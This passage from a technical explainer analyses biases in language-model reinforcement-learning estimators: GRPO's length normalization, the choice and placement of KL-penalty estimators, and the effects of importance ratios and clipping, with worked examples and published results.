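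In principle, an auditor could test for a reversal by estimating the true gradient and the length-normalized update from separate samples and checking whether their inner product is negative. Using the same samples for both makes the estimate too high on average. In the three-outcome example, the average estimate is positive for every batch smaller than 50, although the true value is negative. Schwab's unbiased version avoids this problem, but with 32 trajectories its standard deviation is 3.3 times the quantity it measures.

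### What training runs found

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested the length bias by training the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on MATH questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers got longer as the reward rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward began rising more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers than GRPO without losing accuracy. The paper plots these results but does not state the size of the reduction. A comparison on a Llama model showed the same difference in length.

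Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation. That divisor is the same for every answer in a group, so it can't favor the group's long wrong answers over its short ones, which makes the length divisor the more likely cause.

The paper claims more broadly that this bias may partly explain the growing length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, because answers also grew under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. The altered reward also favors shorter right answers, so it can't explain why right answers would get longer.

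*RL in Name Only?* (2025), a later paper, also observed a length bias with GRPO and traced much of it to training on wrong answers. It compared two versions of a supervised method, and the one trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one trained only on right answers. This fits the altered reward, but adding wrong answers changes more than the length weighting, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the divisor is responsible.

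*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers alone with training on wrong answers alone. GRPO's divisor should favor shorter outputs in the first case and longer outputs in the second, which could have distorted the results. Repeating the experiment with the unbiased variant to check for this did not change the performance trends. Together with the preserved accuracy in the Dr. GRPO experiments, this suggests that the divisor affects length more than accuracy on mathematics problems.

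*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the symptom for practitioners as response length creeping up while accuracy does not. The openings example shows that a run can have the bias without this symptom, so plotting the lengths of right and wrong answers separately is useful. A rising curve for wrong answers still doesn't prove the bias, because as the model learns to solve the easier prompts, the remaining wrong answers come from harder ones, which may need longer answers anyway. A better test is to train a second run with a constant divisor, adjust its learning rate so that the updates are about as large as in the first, and compare the lengths of wrong answers on the prompts that both runs fail.

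### Can a weighting be both unbiased and neutral about length?

Ding and colleagues addressed this in a July 2026 preprint, *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*. Schwab describes it as a study of whether policy optimization can have a correct gradient and also be neutral about length, for different classes of policy and under explicit assumptions about what is realizable. A simple version of the conflict follows from the altered reward.

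Suppose an estimator multiplies each answer's contribution by a weight $w(T)$ that depends only on the answer's length. Call it unbiased if its average is a fixed positive multiple of the true gradient for every policy. Call it neutral if two answers with the same advantage have the same influence whatever their lengths. Now let the policy shift some probability from a right answer of length $T_1$ to a right answer of length $T_2$. The success rate doesn't change, so the true gradient has no component in that direction. The weighted objective changes in proportion to

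$$(1-b)\,\big(w(T_2) - w(T_1)\big)$$

This must be zero for the estimator to be unbiased, so for any $b$ other than 1 the two weights must be equal. The same argument applies to every pair of lengths, so the weight must be constant across lengths.

A constant token weight gives longer answers more influence. If influence is the sum of an answer's token weights, a 1,000-token answer has ten times the influence of a 100-token one, and only $w = 1/T$ makes them equal. Influence can also be measured by the typical size of the answer's gradient. With a constant weight, this size grows with $\sqrt T$ if the tokens' scores are uncorrelated and similar in size, so equal influence requires $w = 1/\sqrt T$. Both of these weights vary with length, so both make the gradient estimate biased.

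The argument applies only if lengths vary among the policy's right answers or among its wrong ones. If all right answers to a prompt have one length, all wrong answers have another, and the baseline is the success rate, Schwab's formulas show that dividing by length only rescales that prompt's gradient. So a difference in average length between right and wrong answers is not enough to change that gradient's direction.

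Neutrality does reduce variance, which is useful in practice. Under the same assumption about scores, a constant divisor gives a 10,000-token answer 100 times the variance of a 100-token answer with the same advantage, so a few long answers can account for most of the noise in a batch. Dividing by the length $T$ overcorrects, giving the long answer a hundredth of the short one's variance, while dividing by $\sqrt T$ would make the variances equal. Either of these length-dependent divisors introduces bias in return for less noise, which can be worthwhile when batches are small.

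Neutrality is harder to defend as a goal in itself. A longer answer contains more choices, and the exact gradient assigns credit or blame to each. When wrong answers are longer, equal token weights put a negative advantage on most of the tokens in a group, as the exact gradient does. This doesn't systematically push probabilities down, because scores average to zero.

Another kind of length fairness doesn't conflict with the true gradient and can reduce a distortion caused by clipping. When a model trains on samples from an older policy, clipping can discard different shares of long and short answers. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) proves that making the acceptance rate more equal across lengths raises a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the clipped update and the true one, if clipping doesn't badly distort the gradient at any given length.

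To shorten answers, a per-token penalty in the reward is easier to control than a length divisor. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, right answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens receive 0.99 and 0.9, and wrong ones receive $-0.01$ and $-0.1$. The reward then favors shorter answers whether they are right or wrong, and an extra 1,000 tokens increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The token terms still need a constant divisor, or the estimator will distort this reward too.

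## Adding a KL penalty without changing what it penalizes

Many runs also penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty helps to preserve abilities that the reward doesn't measure, and it can steady training. The intended objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

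where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Like the policy gradient, the divergence has to be estimated from samples. An estimate can have the right value on average while its gradient is too weak, zero or even reversed. If the gradient is reversed, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference.

### Three estimators and two placements

John Schulman described three estimators in a 2020 blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence*. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ for a sampled answer $y$, they are

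$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The average of $k_1$ is the divergence by definition, but $k_1$ is negative for any answer that the policy gives less often than the reference does. $k_3$ adds $u-1$ to $k_1$, which makes every value nonnegative and leaves the average unchanged, because $u-1$ averages to zero when the reference's probabilities sum to 1. $k_2$ is never negative either, but its average is close to the divergence only when the policy is close to the reference.

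Suppose an answer is a single token with two options. The reference gives the first option probability 0.9, and the policy gives it 0.5:

| Sampled token | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $-0.588$ | 0.173 | 0.212 |
| Second | 1.609 | 1.295 | 0.809 |
| Average | 0.511 | 0.734 | 0.511 |

The true divergence is 0.511. $k_1$ has a standard deviation of 1.10 around it and $k_3$ only 0.30, so $k_3$ measures the divergence better here. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, argue that GRPO uses $k_3$ because of a mistaken assumption that an estimator that measures the divergence well also gives a good gradient.

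The code can use an estimate $k$ in two ways. It can subtract $\beta k$ from the answer's reward as a plain number, without differentiating it, as early training from human feedback did with $k_1$. Or it can add $\beta k$ to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does with $k_3$. The gradient of the average estimate has one term for each placement:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,k(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]}_{\text{in the reward}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta k\right]}_{\text{in the loss}}$$

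The left-hand term arises because the parameters affect how often each answer is sampled, and the right-hand term arises because the estimate itself depends on them. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled answers as fixed, so a KL penalty in the loss produces only the right-hand term. Putting it in the reward instead produces only the left-hand term.

Write $s$ for the score. What each placement yields then follows from the derivatives of the estimators:

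| Estimator | Derivative | Average gradient in the reward | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | $s$ | The intended one | Zero |
| $k_2$ | $k_1 s$ | Not the intended one | The intended one |
| $k_3$ | $(1-u)\,s$ | The intended one minus that of $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$ | That of $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$ |

Putting $k_1$ in the reward gives the correct gradient in expectation, because the term it drops is the average score, which is zero. Putting $k_1$ in the loss leaves only that term, so the penalty's expected gradient is zero. The derivative of $k_2$ is $k_1$ times the score, which is what $k_1$ contributes in the reward, so Liu and colleagues treat $k_2$ in the loss and $k_1$ in the reward as interchangeable on fresh samples. Putting $k_3$ in the loss gives, in expectation, the gradient of the forward KL, which swaps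 the policy and the reference, instead of the intended reverse KL.

Variants of $k_3$ can have the same average value but different average gradients. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) considers $k_1 + \lambda(u-1)$, whose average is the true divergence for every $\lambda$. When this estimator is used in the loss, its average gradient is $\lambda$ times the gradient of the forward KL. With $\lambda = 0$ the average gradient is zero, with $\lambda = 1$ the estimator is GRPO's penalty, and with $\lambda = -1$ it would push the policy away from the reference.

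Using the same estimate in both places restores the full gradient if the estimate equals the true divergence on average, as $k_1$ and $k_3$ do. The two terms must also have the same scale, so dividing only the reward part by the group's standard deviation would make the gradient wrong.

### A penalty with the wrong sign

In the one-token example, let a single parameter set the probability $p$ of the first token through the logistic function. The intended gradient of the divergence is

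$$p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{p}{0.9} - \log\frac{1-p}{0.1}\right)$$

Training subtracts this gradient, so a negative value raises $p$. That is the right direction whenever $p$ is below 0.9:

| Average gradient of the penalty | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | $-0.549$ | $-0.396$ |
| $k_1$ in the reward | $-0.549$ | $-0.396$ |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | $-0.549$ | $-0.396$ |
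| $k_3$ in the loss | $-0.400$ | $-0.800$ |
| $k_3$ in the reward | $-0.149$ | $+0.404$ |

At $p = 0.1$, putting $k_3$ in the reward drives the policy away from the reference, because $k_3$ is positive both for tokens the policy uses too rarely and for those it uses too often. The underused first token has a $k_3$ of 5.80 and the second has 1.31, so the first token loses more reward and becomes even less likely. $k_1$ avoids this because it is $-2.20$ for the first token, which turns the penalty into a bonus.

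The reversal also occurs when $p$ is above the reference value of 0.9. There the second token is underused, and putting $k_3$ in the reward makes it rarer still. In this example the penalty pushes the policy toward the reference only when $p$ is between about 0.27 and 0.9. A policy trained on the penalty alone would eventually settle on a single token, even though the divergence the penalty is meant to reduce is smallest at $p = 0.9$.

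When the policy is close to the reference, putting $k_3$ in the loss approximates the intended gradient well. At $p = 0.85$, it gives a gradient of $-0.050$, compared with the intended $-0.059$. Putting $k_3$ in the reward gives only $-0.009$, so it hardly restrains the policy even when the sign is right.

### The *Comedy of Estimators* experiments

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in the reward and in the loss. They began with a two-parameter toy model that generates sequences of zeros and ones, where the chance of a one depends on how many ones came before. The model's exact gradient has a known formula. In 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, the average gradient stayed close to the exact gradient only with $k_1$ in the reward. Putting $k_3$ in the reward gave the largest bias, and putting $k_1$ in the loss gave relatively low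 variance but high bias.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH. To avoid other distortions, they used RLOO on fresh samples, with five answers per prompt and up to 1,024 tokens per answer. The penalty weights were 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

| Configuration | Training on fresh samples | Asynchronous training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Stable | Stable |
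| $k_1$ in the loss | Unstable at some weights | Unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every weight | Unstable |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Stable | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at every weight except 0.1. Qwen's was unstable at 1 and normal at 0.05. The paper's text and a figure caption give conflicting results for Qwen at 0.1.

Shah and colleagues compared the two stable configurations on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH500 and MATH², and on college-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, which the training did not cover. At a weight of 0.05, $k_1$ in the reward had the higher scores. The table gives its average relative gain over $k_3$ in the loss, so a gain of 10% would raise a score of 50 to 55:

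| Model | Mathematics | Physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These gains don't prove that removing the bias caused the improvement. The same $\beta$ can restrain the policy by different amounts in the two configurations, and scores fell in both as $\beta$ rose. Comparing the trained Qwen models, Shah and colleagues found that the forward KL stayed lower with $k_3$ in the loss, as expected from its gradient, and that the outputs were less varied with $k_1$ in the reward. They concluded that neither difference directly explains the scores.

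Another of their experiments gives better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps with a weight of 0.1 and put $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which restores the term that $k_3$ in the loss omits. This beat using $k_3$ only in the loss. It also did best on the science questions, while $k_1$ in the reward did best on mathematics. Putting $k_1$ in both places also beat using $k_3$ only in the loss.

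A run doesn't necessarily need a KL penalty. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, no penalty worked best. Using $k_1$ in the loss or $k_3$ in the reward again tended to hurt performance.

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the policy keeps updating while another process generates samples from older versions of it. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with Dr. GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. They used a penalty weight of only 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level allows older samples. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10. Training could become unstable without a penalty, but $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss both prevented this. In the final tests of the MATH model, $k_1$ in the reward was again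 ahead. No configuration gives the exact gradient here, because the samples come from an older policy and would need correction by importance ratios. They add that periodically resetting the reference model can close the gap between runs with and without a penalty.

### Why a useless penalty can hurt and a biased one can be stable

The derivative of $k_1$ is the score $s$, so putting $k_1$ in the loss changes an answer's contribution to the gradient from $A\,s$ to $(A-\beta)\,s$, where $A$ is the advantage. This subtracts $\beta$ from every advantage, which is equivalent to choosing a worse baseline. In an RLOO group of five with one right answer, the advantages are 1 for the right answer and $-0.25$ for each wrong one. With $\beta = 1$ they become 0 and $-1.25$, so the right answer is no longer reinforced. The average gradient over many groups is unchanged, but the gradient from each batch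 is noisier.

This noise also affects groups whose answers all earn the same reward. These groups would otherwise contribute nothing, but each answer in them contributes $-\beta s$. As more prompts produce such groups, the useful gradient shrinks and the noise remains, so AdamW can take steps that are mostly noise. In a small simulation by Tang and Munos, training with only $k_1$ in the loss made the divergence grow, probably because the parameters drifted at random.

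Noise may not explain all of the instability in the language-model runs. The noise should grow with the penalty weight, yet Llama was unstable at 0.05 and stable at 0.1. The Qwen run with $k_1$ in both the reward and the loss also trained well despite having the same extra noise. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with $k_1$ in the loss and a weight of 0.5, and the result was nearly the same as without a penalty. So $k_1$ in the loss does not work as a penalty, but whether it harms training seems to depend on the run.

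The extra $\beta$ acts like a baseline, but its average effect is no longer zero when GRPO divides by length. Putting $k_1$ in the loss then penalizes short answers, and the penalty doesn't depend on the reference model.

$k_3$ in the loss is stable because its gradient multiplies the score by $1-u$, which always has the same sign as the intended factor, $-\log u$. Every sampled token that the policy overuses therefore becomes less likely, and every one that it underuses becomes more likely. On average, this minimizes the forward KL at each token, which is zero only when the policy matches the reference there.

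However, the two factors differ in size when the policy is far from the reference. If the policy uses a token 100 times as often as the reference does, the intended factor is 4.6, while $1-u$ is 0.99 and cannot exceed 1. If the policy uses a token a hundredth as often, the factors are $-4.6$ and $-99$. Tokens of this second kind are rare in the samples, but one of them can dominate an update. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of $1-u$ equals the chi-square divergence, which can be very large or infinite, so using $k_3$ in the loss can be unstable.

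It also changes where training ends. Suppose a reference model solves a prompt 10% of the time, the reward is 0 or 1, and the policy can freely choose its success rate. At the optimum, the success rates are:

| Penalty weight | Intended penalty | $k_3$ in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 31.6% |

With a small weight, the forward KL keeps more of the wrong answers because it heavily penalizes assigning low probability to outputs that the reference often produces. With a large weight, it lets the policy move further from the reference. No single change to $\beta$ would make the two penalties equivalent across prompts.

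In the runs by Liu and colleagues, $k_2$ in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference than $k_3$ did, with less variation in reward and answer length. Both penalties led to lower reward than using no penalty. The penalty weight was 0.5, which is large for this kind of training, so the difference between the two may be smaller in runs that stay near the reference.

The choice matters most when the divergence is large. Tang and Munos give the example of on-policy distillation, where a model learns to match a stronger model on samples it generates itself. In that setting, the KL term is the main training signal instead of a mild restraint. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, a 2026 paper on distillation, accordingly uses $k_1$ in the reward and warns against confusing it with $k_2$ or $k_3$.

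### Penalizing tokens or whole answers

A language model chooses many tokens, and each choice affects which tokens can follow. The gradient of the divergence between whole answers is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(\sum_{j \ge t} k_{1,j}\right) s_t\right]$$

where $k_{1,j}$ is the value of $k_1$ at token $j$ and $s_t$ is the score of token $t$. Each token is responsible for its own divergence and for all the divergence after it. Adding up a separate $k_2$ loss for each token gives only $\sum_t k_{1,t}\,s_t$, which leaves out the later tokens.

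Suppose the policy and the reference both choose between openings A and B with equal probability. After A, the policy matches the reference. After B, it gives the next token probability 0.5 where the reference gives 0.9, a divergence of 0.511. The policy could reduce its total divergence by choosing A more often. The gradient of the total divergence for the first choice is $0.25 \times (0 - 0.511) = -0.128$, but the per-token loss gives that choice a gradient of zero because the policy and the reference agree on it.

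This explains why papers disagree about $k_2$. Liu and colleagues treat the whole answer as one action, in which case using $k_2$ in the loss gives the intended gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) also lists its gradient as unbiased, but for the divergence at a single token. Tang and Munos agree with both results and point out that summing the token losses gives only part of the gradient for whole answers. Squaring the sum of the log-ratios over the answer, instead of squaring each token's log-ratio separately, gives the full gradient.

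With $k_3$ in the loss, each token's term follows the gradient of the forward KL, but the policy generates the preceding tokens. A forward KL between whole answers would instead average over answers from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that the loss summed over tokens doesn't follow even part of the gradient of any standard divergence between whole answers.

Zhang and Ba argue that reasoning models should use the per-token penalty because the whole-answer version penalizes each token for everything that diverges later. In an answer of 10,000 tokens, the first token's penalty is a sum of 10,000 log-ratios, whose noise would be about 100 times that of one log-ratio if they were uncorrelated and similar in size. The per-token penalty can be the better choice if the aim is to keep each next-token distribution near the reference, but that is a different objective from the whole-answer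 one. Zhang and Ba's headline gains don't establish which penalty is better, because they come from combining a new KL estimator with a reference model that slowly follows the policy.

For anyone who wants the per-token penalty, Zhang and Ba repair $k_3$ by multiplying it by $\pi_\theta(y_t)/\text{sg}(\pi_\theta(y_t))$, where sg tells the software to treat its argument as a constant. This factor always equals 1, but its derivative is the score, so it restores the missing term:

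$$k_3\,s + (1-u)\,s = k_1\,s$$

The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so code can calculate the per-token divergence exactly, but this takes a lot of memory. Zhang and Ba compromise by calculating the contribution of the most likely tokens exactly and estimating the rest from a sample.

### KL in the reward fails under GRPO's normalization

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, put the KL penalty in the reward and then applied GRPO's usual normalization. Training collapsed on all three models they tried (Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base). Shah and colleagues found that the same placement was stable, but they used RLOO and Dr. GRPO, neither of which divides by the group's standard deviation.

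The division changes the strength of the penalty from group to group. If all the answers in a group have the same reward, only the KL estimates differ, and the normalized advantage is

$$\frac{-\beta\left(k_i - \text{mean}(k)\right)}{\beta\,\text{std}(k)} = -\frac{k_i - \text{mean}(k)}{\text{std}(k)}$$

so $\beta$ cancels. Apart from the small constant in the denominator, a weight of 0.001 then produces the same update as a weight of 1. The penalty in such a group is as strong as the reward signal in a mixed group. Yao and colleagues attribute the collapse more generally to the way the penalty alters the group's mean and standard deviation.

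Their own method, FRPO, computes the GRPO advantage from the reward alone and then subtracts $\beta\sum_{j \ge t} k_{1,j}$ at each token. This keeps the whole-answer penalty without normalizing it. They measured how often a model solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Averaged over the six mathematics benchmarks, the results were:

| Model | No KL | KL in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
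| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

FRPO did much better than the usual KL loss on the largest model but slightly worse on the middle one. The results support keeping the penalty out of GRPO's normalization more clearly than they support using a whole-answer penalty instead of a per-token one.

Putting the KL penalty in the reward without dividing by the standard deviation has a small advantage. Subtracting the group mean then scales the reward and the penalty equally, and usually makes the KL estimate less noisy.

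### Library settings and a test

Shah and colleagues list the settings that put $k_1$ in the reward:

| Library | Settings |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | `kl_estimator="k1"`, with `use_kl_loss` not set |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

They note that another library, Prime-RL, appears to have removed its KL loss. Option names and defaults change between versions, so an audit should also include the code that builds the loss. These settings are not enough for a GRPO run that still divides by the group's standard deviation, because that is the setup that collapsed in Yao and colleagues' work.

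A wrong gradient won't show up in the logged KL value, because $k_1$ and $k_3$ both measure the divergence correctly on average, whether the code puts them in the reward or the loss. One test is to set every task reward to zero, start the policy some distance from the reference and train on the penalty alone. The divergence should fall steadily. With $k_1$ in the loss it will drift, and with $k_3$ in the reward it may rise. Putting $k_3$ in the loss passes this test, so detecting that error requires comparing gradients. In the one-token example with $p = 0.5$, the gradient averaged over many samples should be $-0.549$, or $-0.549\,(1-1/G)$ if the code subtracts the full group mean from the combined reward. An average of $-0.400$ means that the code is following the gradient of the forward KL.

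## Reusing old samples: importance ratios and clipping

Sampling answers takes a lot of compute, so many runs make several updates from each batch. The first update changes the policy, so later updates use off-policy samples, which come from an older version of the policy. In asynchronous training, the samples are off-policy from the start.

Suppose the one-parameter policy had a success rate of 0.1 when it produced the samples and now has one of 0.2. The true gradient is now 0.16, but REINFORCE on the old samples averages $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$, because right answers are half as common in them as they should be. The importance ratio corrects this. It is the answer's current probability divided by its old one, which is 2 for the right answer and 0.89 for the wrong one. Multiplying each answer's contribution by its ratio brings the average back to 0.16. In general,

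$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\rho(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} = \prod_{t}\rho_t$$

where $\rho_t$ is the ratio for token $t$. The two engines that sample and train can also disagree about these probabilities, which is a separate problem.

### Ratios for whole answers and for single tokens

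The whole-answer ratio gives an unbiased gradient, but it is a product of many factors and can vary enormously. If a few answers have very large ratios, they dominate the average and the rest of the batch hardly counts. The effective sample size measures this loss. For $n$ samples it is $(\sum_i \rho_i)^2 / \sum_i \rho_i^2$. If the logarithms of the token ratios are independent and have standard deviation $s$, the whole-answer ratio is roughly log-normal, and an answer of $T$ tokens leaves a fraction $e^{-Ts^2}$ of the samples:

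| Standard deviation per token | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | 8% | practically none |

A standard deviation of 0.05 means a typical token's probability has changed by only about 5%. Under the same approximation, about one token in 7,600 would have a ratio outside GRPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. The log of clipped tokens would therefore show little sign of a problem, even though a batch of 100 answers had an effective sample size of only eight.

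PPO and GRPO avoid this variance by multiplying each token's score by only that token's ratio. This biases the gradient estimate, because the exact weight also includes the ratios of the earlier and later tokens. The earlier ratios account for how often the current policy reaches this point in an answer, and the later ones account for how it would continue.

The omission can reverse the gradient even when every ratio is inside the clipping range. Suppose an answer has two tokens. The first is A or B, and the second is X or Y. The reward is 1 for AX and BY and 0 otherwise. A single parameter sets the probability $q$ of X, whichever token comes first. If the policy now chooses A 54% of the time, X is the better choice on average, and the gradient for that parameter is $0.08\,q(1-q)$. If the old policy chose A 46% of the time, token-level ratios give $-0.08\,q(1-q)$, because A and B still appear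 in the batch in their old proportions. The sign changes because X and Y have nearly equal expected rewards. If the difference were larger, the same shift would mostly change the gradient's size.

Pang, Luo and Jin (2026), in *TIC-GRPO*, show that GRPO's update estimates the policy gradient at the old policy, plus correction terms. They argue that estimating the gradient there does little harm because runs typically replace the old policy every 4 to 10 updates. To test this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B without importance ratios. Its training reward was about the same as with standard GRPO, and slightly higher late in training. So token-level ratios may contribute little when the policy moves slowly, although this evidence comes from one small model.

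### Which tokens lose their gradient

PPO and GRPO take the smaller of $\rho_t A$ and $\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token's ratio has risen to 1.3. With an advantage of 1, the smaller value is the clipped one, 1.2, which is constant, so the token has no gradient. With an advantage of $-1$, the smaller value is the unclipped one, $-1.3$, which still depends on the policy, so the token keeps its gradient.

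| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Keeps its gradient | Keeps its gradient | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Keeps its gradient | Keeps its gradient, with no limit on its weight |

Clipping therefore removes only the contributions that would move a ratio further outside the range. Updates for other tokens can still push the ratio out of the range, because all tokens share parameters. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the optimizer's momentum can also carry the policy past the bounds.

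The case in the bottom-right cell adds variance. A token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 10 counts ten times as much as it would on fresh samples, and Pang and colleagues point out that a few such tokens can dominate an update. Some systems use dual clipping, which adds a second cap for this case.

Clipping limits how long a batch stays useful. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) notes that PPO can become brittle after more than a handful of updates on the same samples, because clipped answers no longer contribute to the gradient.

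### What GSPO, CISPO and TIC-GRPO trade

**GSPO** (group sequence policy optimization) uses one ratio for the whole answer but takes its $T$-th root, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. This removes nearly all of the variance, along with nearly all of the correction. With 1,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, the geometric mean stays within about half a percent of 1. A clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 would never take effect, so GSPO needs a far narrower one. Clipping then keeps or drops all the tokens of an answer together. Differentiating the root also produces a factor of $1/T$, so GSPO divides each answer's gradient by its length, which causes length bias.

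**CISPO** keeps the token-level ratios but caps the weight instead of removing the gradient. *From log π to π* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight as $\rho_t$ inside the range and the nearest bound outside it, whatever the sign of the advantage. Rare tokens that the policy has just learned to use therefore keep contributing, where GRPO would drop them. However, CISPO also keeps lowering the probability of tokens that have already become much less likely. For example, if a token has a negative advantage and its probability has fallen to a hundredth of its old value, its ratio is 0.01. GRPO gives it a weight of zero, while CISPO gives it 0.8. Fu and colleagues attribute instability to this and propose a weight that shrinks smoothly as the ratio falls. They also rank CISPO as less biased than GRPO for such tokens, but if the ratio itself is the correct weight, CISPO is closer to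 it only for ratios above 0.4.

**TIC-GRPO**, the method of Pang and colleagues, uses the whole-answer ratio without the root, which gives an estimate of the gradient at the current policy, as the exact formula does. When the ratio exceeds an upper bound, the method replaces it with a constant, so the answer contributes no gradient, whether its advantage is positive or negative. With 1,000 tokens, a standard deviation of 0.02 per token and an upper bound of 1.2, about 27% of the sampled answers would exceed the bound. They would account for about half of the total weight, because the policy has become more likely to produce them. Pang and colleagues prove faster convergence than for GRPO and report higher accuracy than GRPO and GSPO, but the method follows the current gradient well only if the policy stays close to the old one.

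### What clipping leaves behind when rewards are random

If a coin toss decides whether each answer gets a reward of 0 or 1, all policies have the same expected reward, so the true gradient is zero. Any consistent movement of the policy must then come from the estimator or the optimizer.

With random rewards, the advantage $A$ is independent of the answer and averages zero. Its positive and negative parts are therefore equally large on average. Call that average $m$, so that $m = \mathbb{E}[\max(A,0)] = \mathbb{E}[\max(-A,0)]$. Without clipping, a token's contribution $\rho_t A\,s_t$ averages to zero, where $s_t$ is the token's score. Clipping removes the positive half above the upper bound and the negative half below the lower bound, which leaves

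$$\begin{cases} -m\,\rho_t\,s_t & \text{if } \rho_t > 1+\varepsilon \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho_t \le 1+\varepsilon \\ +m\,\rho_t\,s_t & \text{if } \rho_t < 1-\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

Training pushes tokens above the upper bound down and tokens below the lower bound up. (This assumes that an answer's own reward has not already influenced its ratio, which holds if each answer is used in only one update. With repeated passes over the same answers, the ratios start to depend on the random rewards.)

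These pushes move the policy back toward the old one, but they affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with an old probability above $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$ can never reach a ratio of 1.2. For example, the slides for *Spurious Rewards* (2025) describe a token at 0.85, which would need a new probability of 1.02. Such a token can still fall below the lower bound, so clipping can push its probability up but never down.

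Suppose the old policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15. If random updates raise the rare token's probability to 0.19, its ratio is 1.27 and the leftover gradient for its logit is $-0.154\,m$. If they lower it by the same amount, to 0.11, its ratio is 0.73 and the leftover gradient is $+0.098\,m$. The leftover gradient is larger in magnitude when the rare token has gained probability than when it has lost it. Each new batch resets the old policy, so these differences can accumulate and make the common token more common.

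*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the same asymmetry through entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over tokens. The paper proves that the upper bound lowers entropy and the lower bound raises it when most of the probability lies on a few tokens, as it does in pretrained language models. In experiments with random rewards, entropy fell across a broad set of model families. The paper also shows that adjusting the two bounds separately can control entropy in ordinary training.

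### The random-reward experiments

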